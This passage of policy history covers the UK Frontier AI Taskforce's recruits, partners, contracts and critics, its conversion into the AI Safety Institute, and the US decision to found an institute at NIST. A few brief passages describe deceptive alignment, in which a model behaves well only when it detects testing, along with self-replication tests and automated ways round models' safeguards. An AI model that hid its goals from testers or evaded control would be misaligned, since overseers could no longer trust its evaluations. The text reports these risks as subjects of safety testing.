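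Rumman Chowdhury came from Humane Intelligence, which she had co-founded, to work on safety infrastructure and AI's effects on society. She had helped lead a large public event at DEF CON, a hacker conference, where people tried to make generative AI systems misbehave. She had earlier run Twitter's team on the ethics and transparency of machine learning.

Nitarshan Rajkumar was the fourth outsider. Hogarth wrote that Michelle Donelan had recruited him and that he had paused his doctorate to join her department in April. Hogarth's account is better evidence for Rajkumar's starting date than UKTN's later report, because Hogarth worked with him and wrote it only five months later. Rajkumar therefore probably had no official part in the March announcement of the Taskforce.

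Of these four, only Krueger had published work that clearly placed him in the AI safety community. Gal was better known for machine learning in general, and Chowdhury came from a field focused on bias and other harms from systems already in use.

Jade Leung was the recruit from a frontier developer, OpenAI, where she had led work on how to govern artificial general intelligence, including safety rules for the company's next generation of systems. In its second report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) recommended her Oxford doctoral thesis on AI governance.

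The director, Ollie Ilott, was a career official who had run Sunak's domestic private office. Before that, he had led the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team in the first year of the pandemic and worked on Brexit. Hogarth praised his skill at recruiting teams and thanked Sunak for releasing him. Ilott probably mattered as much to the pace of the work as any of the researchers, because an outsider with good ideas about testing AI could easily have spent those months learning how to hire people and sign contracts in government.

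### Years of experience

Hogarth measured his progress by the total years his researchers had spent on frontier AI. He wrote that when he arrived in June, the department employed one such researcher, Rajkumar, who had three years of experience. The total reached 50 years by 7 September and 150 by 30 October, and he described the second increase as tripling the team's capacity.

These totals do not show how many people Hogarth had hired. Fifty years could mean five professors with ten years each or 25 recent graduates with two. He did not explain what he counted as frontier AI, or whether he included people like Gal who kept another job. If he counted only work on the large language models behind chatbots, which were only about five years old, 150 years would imply about thirty researchers or more, but if he counted any deep learning research, a few senior academics could have supplied much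 of the total.

Ilott would have added nothing to the 150-year total, and a biologist able to judge a chatbot's advice on growing a virus might not have either. The total measures the team's background rather than its work, so the Taskforce could have reached it without finishing any evaluations. It is also little help in judging outside influence, because ten years at DeepMind add as much to it as ten years at Oxford.

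In September, Hogarth said that some of the team had experience at DeepMind or Microsoft, and that others had experience at one of three organisations in the AI safety community: the Center for AI Safety, Redwood Research or the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. He did not say how many people came from each, so it is unclear whether that community supplied most of the team or just a few of its members.

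Hogarth's approach to recruiting helps to explain why so many of the people he named were worried about the dangers of AI. He said his hardest task was persuading leading researchers to join the government, because AI companies paid far more and offered more prestige. He decided to compete on the importance of the mission. One advertisement, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive*, sought people who "care deeply about the societal impacts and long-term implications of their work". That appeal would have worked best on researchers who already thought AI might be very dangerous, because they would have had more reason to take a pay cut to work on it.

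Outsiders also helped to find recruits. After a trip to the San Francisco Bay Area, Hogarth wrote that he had only just learned that some AI researchers had been urging people they knew to join the Taskforce, and that others had used their goodwill with company leaders to argue for its work. Hogarth benefited from this informal support, so his remark is direct evidence of it, but he gave no names, and some of these people may have worked for the companies themselves. The press reported in September that hundreds of people had applied, so the Taskforce did not depend wholly on such contacts.

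### The eleven partners

Hogarth announced six partner organisations in the September report, three more in mid-October and the last two on 30 October. In the table below, a partner counts as part of the AI safety community, regardless of who funds it, if its main concern is severe harm from advanced AI.

| Partner | Kind of organisation | Work with the Taskforce |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals | AI safety non-profit | Risks from models slightly more capable than the best existing ones |
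| Redwood Research | AI safety non-profit | Discussions on the same subject |
| Center for AI Safety | AI safety non-profit | Contact with the wider scientific community before the summit |
| Apollo Research | AI safety organisation | Loss of human control over AI |
| RAND | Non-profit for policy research of many kinds | Discussions on the same subject as ARC Evals |
| Collective Intelligence Project | Non-profit for the governance of new technology | Tests of effects on society |
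| OpenMined | Non-profit that builds open-source software | Technical systems for safety research shared between organisations |
| Trail of Bits | Cybersecurity company | Tests of models' cyber abilities |
| Faculty | British AI company | AI safety research |
| Gryphon Scientific | Scientific consultancy | Language models in the life sciences |
| Advai | British AI company | Weaknesses of language models |

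By this rule, four of the eleven belonged to the AI safety community, three were other non-profits and four were companies. RAND is the hardest to place. It studies almost every area of public policy, but the Taskforce wanted it for the same work as ARC Evals. Counting RAND as part of the AI safety community would raise that group to five of the eleven, still less than half.

The partners had very different tasks. ARC Evals had run its self-replication tests on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Apollo specialised in deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves as its developers want while secretly having other goals. Such a model might pass an ordinary test by behaving well whenever it detects that it is being tested. Many firms could have tested whether a chatbot would help a hacker, but in 2023 very few groups outside the AI companies had experience testing models for deception or self-replication.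 Without the safety organisations, the Taskforce would probably have had to start this work from scratch or borrow staff from the companies it was testing.

They also knew how to work with limited access. On 7 September Hogarth wrote that the companies had promised access deep enough that his researchers would not be "constrained" in their evaluations. By 30 October he was writing that the Taskforce had worked since June to secure that access. ARC Evals, one of the partners, had already tested GPT-4 on terms set by a company and knew how limited access affected the results.

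Much of the outside expertise the Taskforce drew on had begun at OpenAI. Heidy Khlaaf, who led the work at Trail of Bits, had run OpenAI's safety evaluation of Codex, a model that writes computer code. Christiano and Beth Barnes, the head of ARC Evals, had also worked there. All three had left OpenAI by 2023.

The Collective Intelligence Project's founders, Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, joined the Taskforce on secondment to develop tests of how frontier models affect society. OpenMined's role was to build and deploy technical systems that would let governments and research organisations work together on AI safety. In its announcement, OpenMined described the partnership as part of a broader effort to assess models before and after release.

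### What the companies on the list earned

The department published contracts with all four commercial partners. The largest sum, £658,800 across three contracts, went to Trail of Bits for tests of what models could do in cybersecurity. The first contract listed on Contracts Finder (2023), the government's public register of contracts, was worth £164,700 for four weeks' work from 24 July, more than six weeks before Hogarth announced the partnership. The second was worth £88,000 over two weeks in September, and the third £406,100 up to 30 October.

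Faculty's contract, also on Contracts Finder, was worth £487,325 and ran from 5 September to 3 November, the day after the summit ended. The department chose the company without a competition, saying it had a "unique capability". It gave the same reason for a contract with Advai, worth £122,870 according to Contracts Finder. Advai (2023) described its task as finding weaknesses in large language models and working out what those weaknesses meant for security. The company had grown out of work for the Ministry of Defence.

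Gryphon Scientific received the smallest contract, listed at £52,776 on the Contracts Finder register, to study whether language models could speed up progress in the life sciences. The subject mattered for safety because a model that speeds up ordinary biology may also help someone make a pathogen.

The six contracts total about £1.32 million, a little over 1% of the Taskforce's £100 million. Half of the £1.32 million was for cybersecurity. The contracts don't show what the department paid the other seven partners, if anything, so it is unclear from them whether the safety organisations worked for money, for influence or because they thought the work was important. They show that the Taskforce spent money on fairly conventional research into cyberattacks and biology, as well as working with people who feared losing control of AI.

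Most of this work was due by the summit. In the second progress report, Hogarth promised ten-minute demonstrations at the summit on misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. According to the October announcement, reprinted in Vigilance Security Magazine, the findings of Advai, Gryphon and Faculty would also inform discussions with companies, researchers and civil society groups.

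Two of the companies soon received larger contracts from the institute that replaced the Taskforce. In January 2024 Faculty received one worth £1,054,475, again without a competition, for work that included automated ways of getting round models' safeguards (Contracts Finder, 2024). Gryphon's next contract was worth about £392,000 (Contracts Finder, 2024).

### Hogarth's investments

When Hogarth became chair, he agreed to sell his holdings in foundation model companies. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* lists four investments directly within the Taskforce's scope, in Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He sold his shares in the first three at their value when he became chair in June 2023, so he made no profit from any later rise in their price. He kept a shareholding in Stability AI but arranged to receive no personal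 gain from it.

He also agreed to stay out of purchasing decisions involving companies he had a financial interest in, and not to share confidential information from the Taskforce. He continued to work at Plural, an investment firm, but agreed to take no part in its decisions about companies within the Taskforce's scope. These rules dealt well with the risk that he might enrich himself, but neither they nor any sale of shares could remove the friendships and opinions he had formed as an investor.

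The department dated his chairmanship from 12 June, the day of Sunak's London Tech Week speech, and the agreement on his investments from 14 June. So he had probably agreed to lead the Taskforce before Sunak presented it as a safety project, though the public did not learn of his appointment until six days later. This makes it more likely that he had some influence on the change of purpose, but it does not show that he caused it.

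In a less familiar case, Hogarth sold his shares in Faculty, although officials had decided that the company was outside the Taskforce's scope. The department then hired Faculty for AI safety research without a competition. The register doesn't give a date for the sale. Even if he still owned the shares on 5 September, the rules required him to take no part in the decision to hire Faculty, and the fixed price meant that he could not profit from it.

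Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, had also helped to write the AI Council briefing that asked for a "proving ground" for foundation models. His company was then paid to do some of that work. Faculty's commercial interest was as clear as any in the Taskforce's early months, and it had nothing to do with effective altruism. This does not amount to misconduct, and Faculty may well have been the best firm available.

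### The criticism from The Citizens

Most of the detailed criticism of the Taskforce's membership came from The Citizens, a non-profit journalism group, in October 2023. Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* is based on the same investigation, so the two should count as one source. The Citizens argued that large technology companies and effective altruism had together led the government to worry about a distant catastrophe instead of present harms. It said the companies would benefit greatly, because talk of future dangers distracted from their current conduct and could justify rules that kept out smaller rivals.

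Byline Times's evidence about the companies mostly concerned past jobs and money. Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two of DeepMind's founders, had invested in Clifford's company, Entrepreneur First. Google had given Bengio's institute about $10 million since 2016. The department did not answer when Byline Times asked whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI, his former employer. The question was fair because a shareholder in OpenAI would have had a stake in how the government judged its models.

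OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had promised to give the government access to their models so that officials could look for faults, but they then refused to hand over the weights. The Citizens wrote as though the companies would get early access to models through the Taskforce, a serious mistake that makes the arrangement look like a favour to them.

The evidence on effective altruism centred on Christiano and Krueger. The Citizens, linking to a disclosure by Open Philanthropy, reported that when Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Christiano worked for OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and was living with Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky. By 2023 Karnofsky was advising ARC. Byline Times added that Ought, a non-profit where Christiano was a director, had taken $5 million from a fund set up by Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the collapsed cryptocurrency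 exchange FTX. The funding was embarrassing for Ought, but it is hard to see how it would have affected any test of an AI model.

The Citizens listed five grants to Krueger worth about $2.3 million in all. About $1.25 million came from Open Philanthropy and $880,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, with the rest from two smaller funds linked to effective altruism. The Citizens also said he had helped Mila obtain a $2.4 million grant from Open Philanthropy. Byline Times wrote that he had "personally received" the $2.3 million, which could suggest that he kept the money. Research grants normally pay for students, staff and equipment, so the sum better indicates how much his research depended on these donors.

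Such dependence matters even if nobody behaves badly, because a researcher whose next grant depends on a donor who fears losing control of AI has a reason to keep finding that subject important. But donors also pick researchers who already agree with them, so one can't tell from a grant whether the money or the opinion came first. The Citizens also tended to treat the whole Taskforce as if it resembled Krueger and Christiano. It did not discuss the three national security officials on the board or the money that went to Trail of Bits and Faculty.

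The most specific conflict involved Christiano and ARC Evals. Hogarth announced on the same day that Christiano would advise the Taskforce and that ARC Evals, part of the organisation Christiano had co-founded, would be a partner. Christiano could therefore advise on work that his own organisation might do. IBTimes UK's *Britain's AI task force aims to tackle cybersecurity threats* reported, in rather confused wording, that board members had joined as individuals and accepted some limit on contracts with their organisations. Hogarth wrote only that all appointments would comply with the department's normal policy on conflicts of interest. When Byline Times asked what this meant in practice, the department did not reply. Publishing a declaration for each adviser, like the one for Hogarth, would have been easy and would have answered much of the criticism.

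Clifford's later career gave the critics another argument. When he joined Anthropic in 2026, he at first planned to stay on as chair of ARIA. An MP called this a "clear conflict of interest", according to The Stack. Anthropic replied that he would take no part in ARIA business involving the company, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*. He resigned from ARIA soon afterwards. TNW's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* noted that nobody had accused him of doing anything improper. Still, his move shows how easily someone could go from building the government's testing body to working for a company it tested.

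After David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, attacked Open Philanthropy for financing exaggerated fears about AI, a spokesperson defended its funding in general terms, telling Fortune (2025) that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks and also wanted its benefits. The spokesperson answered the accusation of hostility to technology, but not the British concern that one donor's grantees were advising a government body while other groups had no comparable access.

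### Who was missing

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, later made a broader complaint. It argued that in 2023 concern about existential risk had often drawn policymakers' attention away from harms that companies were already causing. It cited a Politico article by Laurie Clarke about the influence of "Silicon Valley doomers" on Sunak. Byline Times had referred its readers to the same article, so the agreement between these critics is weaker evidence than it appears.

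The board's membership is the best evidence for the complaint. No member represented workers, consumers or people whom an automated system had treated unfairly. Stokes-Lampard could speak about patients, but from a doctor's perspective. In the week the board was announced, the Trades Union Congress (TUC), which represents most British unions, launched its own AI taskforce to campaign for laws protecting workers. Job losses and monopoly, which the AI Council had warned about in April, appear in neither of Hogarth's progress reports.

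Chowdhury and the Collective Intelligence Project brought some of the missing expertise, and harm to society was one of the four subjects Hogarth planned to demonstrate at the summit. But they were experts on social harm and did not speak for any affected group. Hogarth also announced Chowdhury's recruitment only on 30 October, two days before the summit began.

This imbalance had causes besides money from Open Philanthropy. Hogarth wanted people who could test the most capable models, had only a few months to find them and could not match the salaries that companies paid. A trade union or a privacy charity was unlikely to have anyone who could check whether a model would help with a cyberattack. Such groups could have told him which other dangers were worth testing for, but he would have had to ask them before deciding what the Taskforce would study.

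## The Taskforce becomes the AI Safety Institute, October and November 2023

Six days before the Bletchley Park summit, Rishi Sunak announced that Britain would set up a permanent institute to test advanced AI. The Taskforce became that institute on 2 November, the summit's second and last day. Over the summer, several outside groups had published plans for something similar, and one had presented its ideas in Downing Street. Ministers adopted the proposals they could carry out with the companies' consent and passed over nearly all those that would have needed a law.

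### Sunak's case for an institute

In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, given at the Royal Society on 26 October, Sunak (2023) said that the only people testing the safety of AI were the organisations developing it. He argued that the government should not rely on them "marking their own homework", a phrase Ian Hogarth had used in September, because they were competing to build the best models quickly. He added that only governments could properly assess risks to national security.

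He overstated the companies' monopoly on testing, since ARC Evals had tested GPT-4 before its release and was by then a Taskforce partner. The UK government was more careful a week later, writing in the institute's founding paper that a small number of private organisations were evaluating the most advanced systems.

Sunak also read out the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, which he attributed to hundreds of leading AI experts. When he explained why leaders had to act, he said that many of "the biggest developers of this technology" were giving the same warning. An outside group had written the statement, but the companies' agreement seems to have made it more persuasive to him, as in June. He told the public not to lose sleep over the risk and acknowledged that some experts thought it would never happen.

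Sunak also used this uncertainty to argue against legislation. He asked how the government could write laws for something it did not yet fully understand, and promised not to "rush to regulate". The CBI (2023), which represents British employers, welcomed that promise the same day. For Sunak, the institute was an alternative to regulation, at least for the time being, whereas many of the outsiders who wanted the government to test AI had wanted the tests to support regulation.

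Neither Sunak nor Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary, said who had suggested making the Taskforce permanent. In her foreword to the founding paper, Donelan pointed to an event rather than any adviser or campaign, calling the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity".

### What the institute inherited

Besides evaluating models, the institute was to conduct basic safety research and exchange information. The research was to focus on questions that companies and universities were neglecting, such as how to avoid underestimating a model, since testers may fail to bring out an ability that a criminal would later find.

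The exchange of information was meant to address how little governments knew about the companies' work. The UK government observed that developers had no clear way to tell it about their systems, and that competition law and trade secrets limited what they could tell one another. It suggested the institute could act as a trusted go-between. It also considered setting up a way for academics and the public to report harm from systems already in use. Sharing information with the institute would be voluntary.

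Hogarth stayed on as chair, the advisory board continued in its role, and the Taskforce's researchers became the core of the new staff. The government promised to match the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. The institute would also have priority access to new public supercomputers, including one in Bristol.

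Two parts of the Taskforce's work stayed in the technology department: finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening Britain's own AI capability. Ministers had announced the Taskforce for these purposes in March and funded it in April. Yet in the founding paper they described its overarching objective as the "safe and reliable development and deployment" of advanced AI, as if it had been so from the start.

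The conversion therefore completed the change of purpose that Sunak had begun in June. The AI Council has a weaker claim to credit for the institute than for the original Taskforce, because ministers removed the aim of national capability. Its remaining claim rests on its "proving ground" for testing models.

### The July paper on frontier AI

The most detailed of the summer's proposals, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), argued that governments would have to oversee the most capable models. Three of its six lead authors were outsiders: Markus Anderljung of GovAI, the economist Anton Korinek, and Jess Whittlestone, who had moved to CLTR. The other three worked for OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The paper had 24 authors, who did not necessarily endorse every claim in it.

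They defined frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models that could endanger public safety, for example by helping an amateur make a biological weapon or by evading human control. They saw three difficulties in regulating such models. Dangerous abilities can appear without the developer expecting or noticing them. Misuse is hard to prevent once a model is in wide use, and a model can spread quickly through theft, imitation or open release. Meta had meant to share its LLaMA model only with approved researchers, but users had posted it on several websites within a week of its announcement.

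Anderljung and colleagues concluded that governments needed safety standards, information about what developers were doing, and a way to make developers comply. The options for compliance ranged from voluntary certification, to fines from a supervisory authority, to requiring a licence to release, or even train, a frontier model. They compared licensing with the rules for medicines and aircraft, but thought it was justified only for the most dangerous activities and probably too burdensome for the models of 2023.

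The July paper came closest to describing the institute when it recommended that independent experts examine models, particularly before release. It suggested that some of these experts could come from government agencies, and said they would need skill, time and enough access to test a model under realistic conditions. The paper also warned that a regulator without technical staff was more likely to fall under the industry's influence. That risk is a good argument for hiring researchers into government.

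One large difference is that the institute had no say over whether or how a company released its model. Under the July paper's proposal, test results would determine both, and could rule out release altogether.

"Frontier AI Regulation" introduced "frontier AI" as its own term in July, and ministers renamed the Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. This is weak evidence that the paper influenced them, because its authors' colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind were dealing with the government throughout the summer and could have supplied the word.

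### A national laboratory

The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former Labour prime minister, made a more political proposal. Blair and William Hague, a former Conservative leader, put their names to its report. *A New National Purpose* (Blair and Hague, 2023) called for a national laboratory, provisionally named Sentinel, "to test, understand and control" AI. It would examine the most capable models, recruit leading scientists and invite other countries to join. Companies could pledge to hand over their code and other details, or the law could require it.

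Blair and Hague's proposal is the closest in outline to what Sunak announced in October. It was the summer's clearest proposal for a permanent public laboratory. Blair and Hague also advised Britain to start at once and let other countries join later, and Sunak likewise founded the institute without other countries and offered its work to the world.

The new institute matched the Sentinel proposal less well in its details. Blair and Hague wanted Sentinel to become the "brain" of a British and then an international regulator. They thought the Taskforce's £100 million was too little, noting that DeepMind alone had been spending about £1 billion a year before it merged with another part of Google. They treated Sentinel and the Taskforce as separate bodies, and wanted Sentinel to replace the AI work of the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science. Ministers instead gave the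 testing job to the Taskforce and promised that the new institute would work closely with the Turing.

Their report also shows that an outside proposal could favour the companies. It recommended abolishing the AI Council and prioritising advice from large technology firms, on the grounds that these firms now had most of the expertise in cutting-edge AI. It suggested that someone like the head of a frontier company's laboratory should run Sentinel.

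### Information, reporting and the limits of tests

Other groups focused on the information the government lacked. In *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, published by GovAI, Mulani and Whittlestone suggested a pilot in which leading AI companies would share information with the Office for AI, so that officials could prepare for new abilities before they arrived. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience repeated the idea in its response to the government's white paper, describing the pilot as voluntary. It also wanted mandatory technical standards for developers and early work on regulating frontier models.

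The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent body that studies how data and AI affect people and society, asked for firmer measures. Its *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) made 18 recommendations to the government and the Taskforce. The institute wanted ministers to set aside parliamentary time for a law on foundation models as soon as possible. According to Global Relay's *New report questions credibility of UK approach to AI regulation*, the institute also wanted compulsory reporting by developers and a broad definition of AI safety at the coming summit. In September, the institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023) set out what the government might monitor, from the inputs to AI systems to their effects on individuals and society.

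One piece of advice matches the founding paper especially closely. *Priorities for the UK Foundation Models Taskforce*, posted on the online forum LessWrong while the Taskforce still had its first name, urged it to say publicly that evaluations could not certify a model as "safe". Testers discover only the abilities that their prompts bring out, so a clean result may just mean that they asked the wrong questions. The government later wrote in the founding paper that the institute would not designate any system as safe. Hogarth's team may have taken the advice, but officials also had reason to add the disclaimer without it, since few would want to vouch for a chatbot that might later help someone commit a crime.

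### What ministers adopted

The table sets the main proposals of 2023 beside the institute as ministers founded it.

| Proposal | Who made it | Outcome in November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Public capacity to test advanced models | AI Council; Blair and Hague | Adopted |
| Outside testing before release | AI Council; Anderljung and colleagues | Adopted, with the companies' consent |
| Information-sharing between companies and government | Mulani and Whittlestone; Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Adopted in voluntary form |
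| Compulsory reporting by developers | Ada Lovelace Institute | Not adopted |
| Licences for the most dangerous models | Anderljung and colleagues, as an option | Not adopted |
| A regulator with legal powers over AI | Blair and Hague, in the medium term | Not adopted |
| A pause in training the largest models | Future of Life Institute | Not adopted |

Sunak announced on 12 June that three companies had promised access to their models. Blair and Hague published their report the next day, and the July paper and Ada's briefing came out later. These publications cannot have caused that promise, unless the government had already seen drafts or heard their arguments in private. The summer's proposals are more likely to have affected later decisions, such as making the Taskforce permanent or using the institute as a go-between.

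Everything in the top three rows needed only money and goodwill, while the rest would have meant restricting what companies did or forcing them to act. A critic could read this as evidence that the companies had captured the policy, because Sunak was courting their investment and boasted in the same speech that all the leading AI companies had chosen Britain for their European headquarters.

That reading is too simple for licensing. Staff at OpenAI and DeepMind helped write the July paper that discussed it, and critics feared that licences would protect the leading companies from smaller competitors. The paper was also closer to Sunak's position than the table may suggest. Anderljung and colleagues warned that premature rules could lock in a poor understanding of the technology, and recommended investing in standards and evaluation first. But they also wrote that self-regulation was unlikely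 to be enough, whereas Sunak gave no date or condition for going further.

In 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute was still calling for a regulator with legal powers to compel access to models and set conditions for their release, though it praised the British institute's technical ability, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

### CLTR's access to Downing Street

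There is unusually good evidence that the July paper reached powerful people. In the Politico article that critics of the Taskforce often cited, Laurie Clarke reported on an internal memo from CLTR. According to the memo, the think tank had presented the paper at No 10 to a group that included the Prime Minister's special advisers on AI and senior people from the technology department.

In the same article, Clarke reported that in August 2023 CLTR was arranging a secondment for Whittlestone to work in the department one day a week on AI policy before the summit. In the meantime, she was informally advising several of the department's teams. The article does not show that the secondment took place.

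A think tank has some reason to overstate its connections, but the memo is specific about who attended, and the people it names could easily have contradicted a false claim. The memo shows that CLTR got a hearing, but not that it changed anyone's mind. By then the government already had its promise of access, its safety-minded chair and a date for the summit.

The paper's ideas could also reach the Taskforce through its staff. Jade Leung, one of the paper's lead authors, left OpenAI to join the Taskforce, and Divya Siddarth, another author, came on secondment from the Collective Intelligence Project. Both were in place by the end of October. They could have influenced the choice of tests every day, not just during a presentation at No 10 lasting perhaps an hour.

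Luke Kemp, a CSER-affiliated researcher who himself worked on existential risk, objected to such secondments. He told Politico that there had been a push to move people directly from existential risk organisations into policymaking jobs, and that he had expressed reservations about these organisations trying to get their staff seconded to government. He argued that researchers with deep connections to the companies could not be trusted as fair regulators or scholars.

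Whittlestone replied that she too worried about companies dominating the discussion. She said she had been pressing for more independent experts at the summit to reduce the risk of regulatory capture, and that British policy needed a range of perspectives. More independent experts would dilute the companies' influence, which answers part of Kemp's objection, but he also doubted whether researchers like Whittlestone were independent enough, and she had just written a paper with employees of OpenAI and DeepMind. However, a government that excluded everyone with such connections would have had very few people to ask about testing frontier models.

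Haydn Belfield, also of CSER and an effective altruist himself, gave Politico a less flattering explanation for the community's success. He said its think tanks had been petitioning the government for years and he was not sure they had become any better at it, but the world had got worse. His view deserves some weight because he had little to gain from playing down his own side's skill. It also fits the record from 2021, when similar requests produced one passage in a strategy document and no testing body.

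### Working to the summit's date

Sunak announced the summit in June, soon after the extinction statement (ITPro Today, *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit*, 2023). That left the Taskforce less than five months to hire researchers, find partners and prepare its demonstrations of AI's risks for the delegates. Several of its contracts ended within days of the summit.

The summit probably also explains why ministers made the Taskforce permanent that autumn. The Taskforce already had funding for 2024–25, so they had no budgetary need to do so. But a host government wants something to announce, and an institute gave Sunak a British achievement to present to other leaders and the companies. He called it the world's first, and the American government announced its own institute the following week.

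Ministers launched the institute before much of it was in place. It had no chief executive, and the UK government wrote only that it would start looking for one shortly. The government still had to ask the companies to extend to the institute the access they had given the Taskforce. In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, ministers said its first task would be to set up processes for testing powerful models expected in 2024. They also had not yet published their response to the consultation on the AI white paper, so they founded the institute before settling what regulation it would support.

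### The guests and the people outside

Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit* reported that Matt Clifford, who was organising the summit for Sunak, said only 100 people would be invited because the venue was small. The guests came from governments, AI companies, research and civil society. China was among them, and Sunak defended its inclusion, saying that a serious strategy had to at least try to involve all the leading AI powers.

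The UK Government published strong endorsements of the institute from Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that managing AI's risks depended on governments having the capacity to "measure and monitor" models. His co-founder Jack Clark had built the 2021 proposal with Whittlestone around the same two verbs. Singapore agreed to work with the institute on tests, and Canada and Japan welcomed it. Germany said, less warmly, that it was "interestedly taking notice". Universities and business groups also supported the institute, but the published list included no AI safety non-profit or trade union.

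These endorsements strongly suggest that the companies accepted the institute, but they are only weak evidence that the companies had asked for it. The companies risked little by supporting a body that could not block a release. Still, the institute depended on their cooperation, and their public praise made it somewhat harder for them to refuse access later.

Sunak had proposed an international expert panel inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and the countries at the Bletchley Park summit agreed to a report on the state of the science. The report was to summarise existing research on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI without recommending policies. The UK government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, an outside researcher, to chair the writing group and placed the secretariat inside the institute.

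On 30 October, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners published an open letter to Sunak calling the summit "a missed opportunity". Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, named the letter's organisers as the TUC, the digital rights campaigners Open Rights Group and his own organisation, Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over AI. The signatories included Amnesty International, the American union federation AFL-CIO, Mozilla and some people associated with the AI Council.

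They complained that the government had shut out the workers and communities most affected by AI while the companies that built frontier systems helped shape the rules. They wanted attention for people who had lost a job because of an algorithm or been treated unfairly over a loan because of their postcode. ARTICLE 19's *UK AI safety must start with protecting human rights at home* also objected that the guest list had room for very few civil society representatives.

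The letter came four days after Sunak announced the institute, too late to affect the decision, but the government's plans already covered some of its concerns. In the founding paper, the UK government listed bias, discrimination and loss of privacy among the harms to test for, and said that this work would build on research by the Ada Lovelace Institute and others. The signatories had also asked for an equal say. The Taskforce's advisory board, which passed to the institute at its launch, still had no member from a union or from the communities they wanted represented.

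## The United States decides on an institute at NIST, 2023

On 1 November 2023, the day before Britain launched its institute, Vice President Kamala Harris announced an American one in a speech in London. Two days earlier, President Joe Biden had signed an executive order that gave NIST much of the work the institute would take on, but his instructions to NIST did not mention an institute. Researchers at RAND, the think tank that also worked with the British Taskforce, helped draft the order. There is no comparable evidence that any outsider took part in the decision to found the institute.

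### NIST's tasks in the executive order

An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, but a later president can revoke it. Biden's order, printed in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covers jobs, privacy, civil rights and competition as well as safety. NIST's main tasks are in section 4, on safety and security.

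Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, 270 days to produce guidelines for developing safe AI. NIST had to extend its AI Risk Management Framework to generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. It also had to start developing benchmarks for what AI systems can do, especially in cybersecurity and biology. It had to write procedures for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and help make test environments available.

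The red-teaming procedures were for developers to use on their own models. Biden did not tell NIST to test any models itself. He gave the most sensitive work to the Department of Energy, which had to build tools to check whether a model could help someone create a nuclear, biological or chemical threat.

The order also told the Secretary of Commerce to make developers of "dual-use foundation models" report to the government on their training plans, their protection of the models' weights and the results of their red-teaming. It defined these as large, broadly trained models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping amateurs make weapons or by escaping human control through deception. Until the Secretary set a new threshold, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, or 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences.

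Until NIST wrote its red-teaming guidance, companies had to report the results of any tests they had done on a few named dangers. One was "self-replication or propagation", which ARC Evals had tried to measure in GPT-4 a few months earlier. Its inclusion in a presidential order is a clear sign that the AI safety community's concerns had reached the drafters, though it does not show how.

In the order's opening principles, Biden said that safe AI would require "policies, institutions, and, as appropriate, other mechanisms" for testing systems before use. The phrase could cover an institute but does not create one. In section 4, by contrast, he told the Secretary of Homeland Security to set up a named advisory board on AI safety and security, so the drafters were willing to create a new body in the order. Either nobody had yet decided on an institute at NIST, or the White House was saving the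 announcement for London.

### Harris in London, Raimondo at Bletchley Park

Harris said in a speech at the American embassy that she and Biden "have established" an institute to create rigorous standards for testing AI models (White House, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). This was premature, since the Department of Commerce (2023) wrote the same day that it "will establish" the institute, and gave no opening date, director or budget.

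Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo also told the delegates at Bletchley Park about the institute that day. She said she would almost certainly call on many of the academics and companies in the audience to take part (Sandle and Shepardson, 2023, *US to launch its own AI safety institute*, Reuters).

These announcements went further on testing than Biden's order, which two days earlier had asked NIST only for guidance and benchmarks. The Department of Commerce said the institute would lead the government's work on AI safety, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models". According to the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), the institute would also write technical guidance for regulators on labelling AI-generated content, preventing discrimination by algorithms and protecting privacy.

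NIST could have written its guidelines with its existing staff and structure, so somebody in the administration had to decide, separately from the order, that the work needed an institute. The Department of Commerce attributed that decision to Biden but did not say who had suggested it to him. The department said that the institute would support its responsibilities under the order, and press accounts often treated the order and the institute as a single decision. The Daily Beast wrote that NIST had created the institute "as part of" the order.

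Harris also had a broader idea of AI safety than Sunak, who had read out the extinction statement a week earlier. She agreed that AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons could threaten humanity. But she also described an old man losing his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm and a young father wrongly jailed because of biased face recognition, and asked whether these were not "existential" for the people involved.

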